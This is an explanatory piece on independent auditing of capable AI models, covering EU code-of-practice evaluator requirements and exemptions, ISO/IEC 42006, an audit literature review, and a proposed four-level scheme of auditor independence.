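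Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models must have qualified independent evaluators assess those models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption could excuse many companies as long as evaluators are scarce.

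The standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out the competence and rigour expected of bodies that certify AI management systems (Legara, 2026, *What boards should demand from AI*). Ghanem and Al-Bander say that the standard covers impartiality but not shared technology or evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of integrated AI systems and found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard and over half did not specify who the auditor was.

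The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose go further. They are not binding.

| Level | Independence required of auditors | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Already |
| 2 | Waiting periods for staff who change sides, varied income, published terms | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several accredited auditors, with payment from someone other than the audited company | Possibly early 2027 |
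| 4 | Several separately chosen teams with no shared dependencies | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 3, the auditors assume that at least one of them is honest and competent. That auditor can protect the public only if a single objection can stop an approval or become public. Under a five-of-seven rule, the other six can outvote the objector, so a registry should publish every refusal and its reasons beside the entry.

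Level 4 is the only one of these standards that explicitly requires auditors to be independent of one another. Nobody could meet that requirement literally, because all the teams would probably depend on the same few chip makers and some of the same public research. Chrome's team had the same problem in 2015, and caps on named causes would avoid it.
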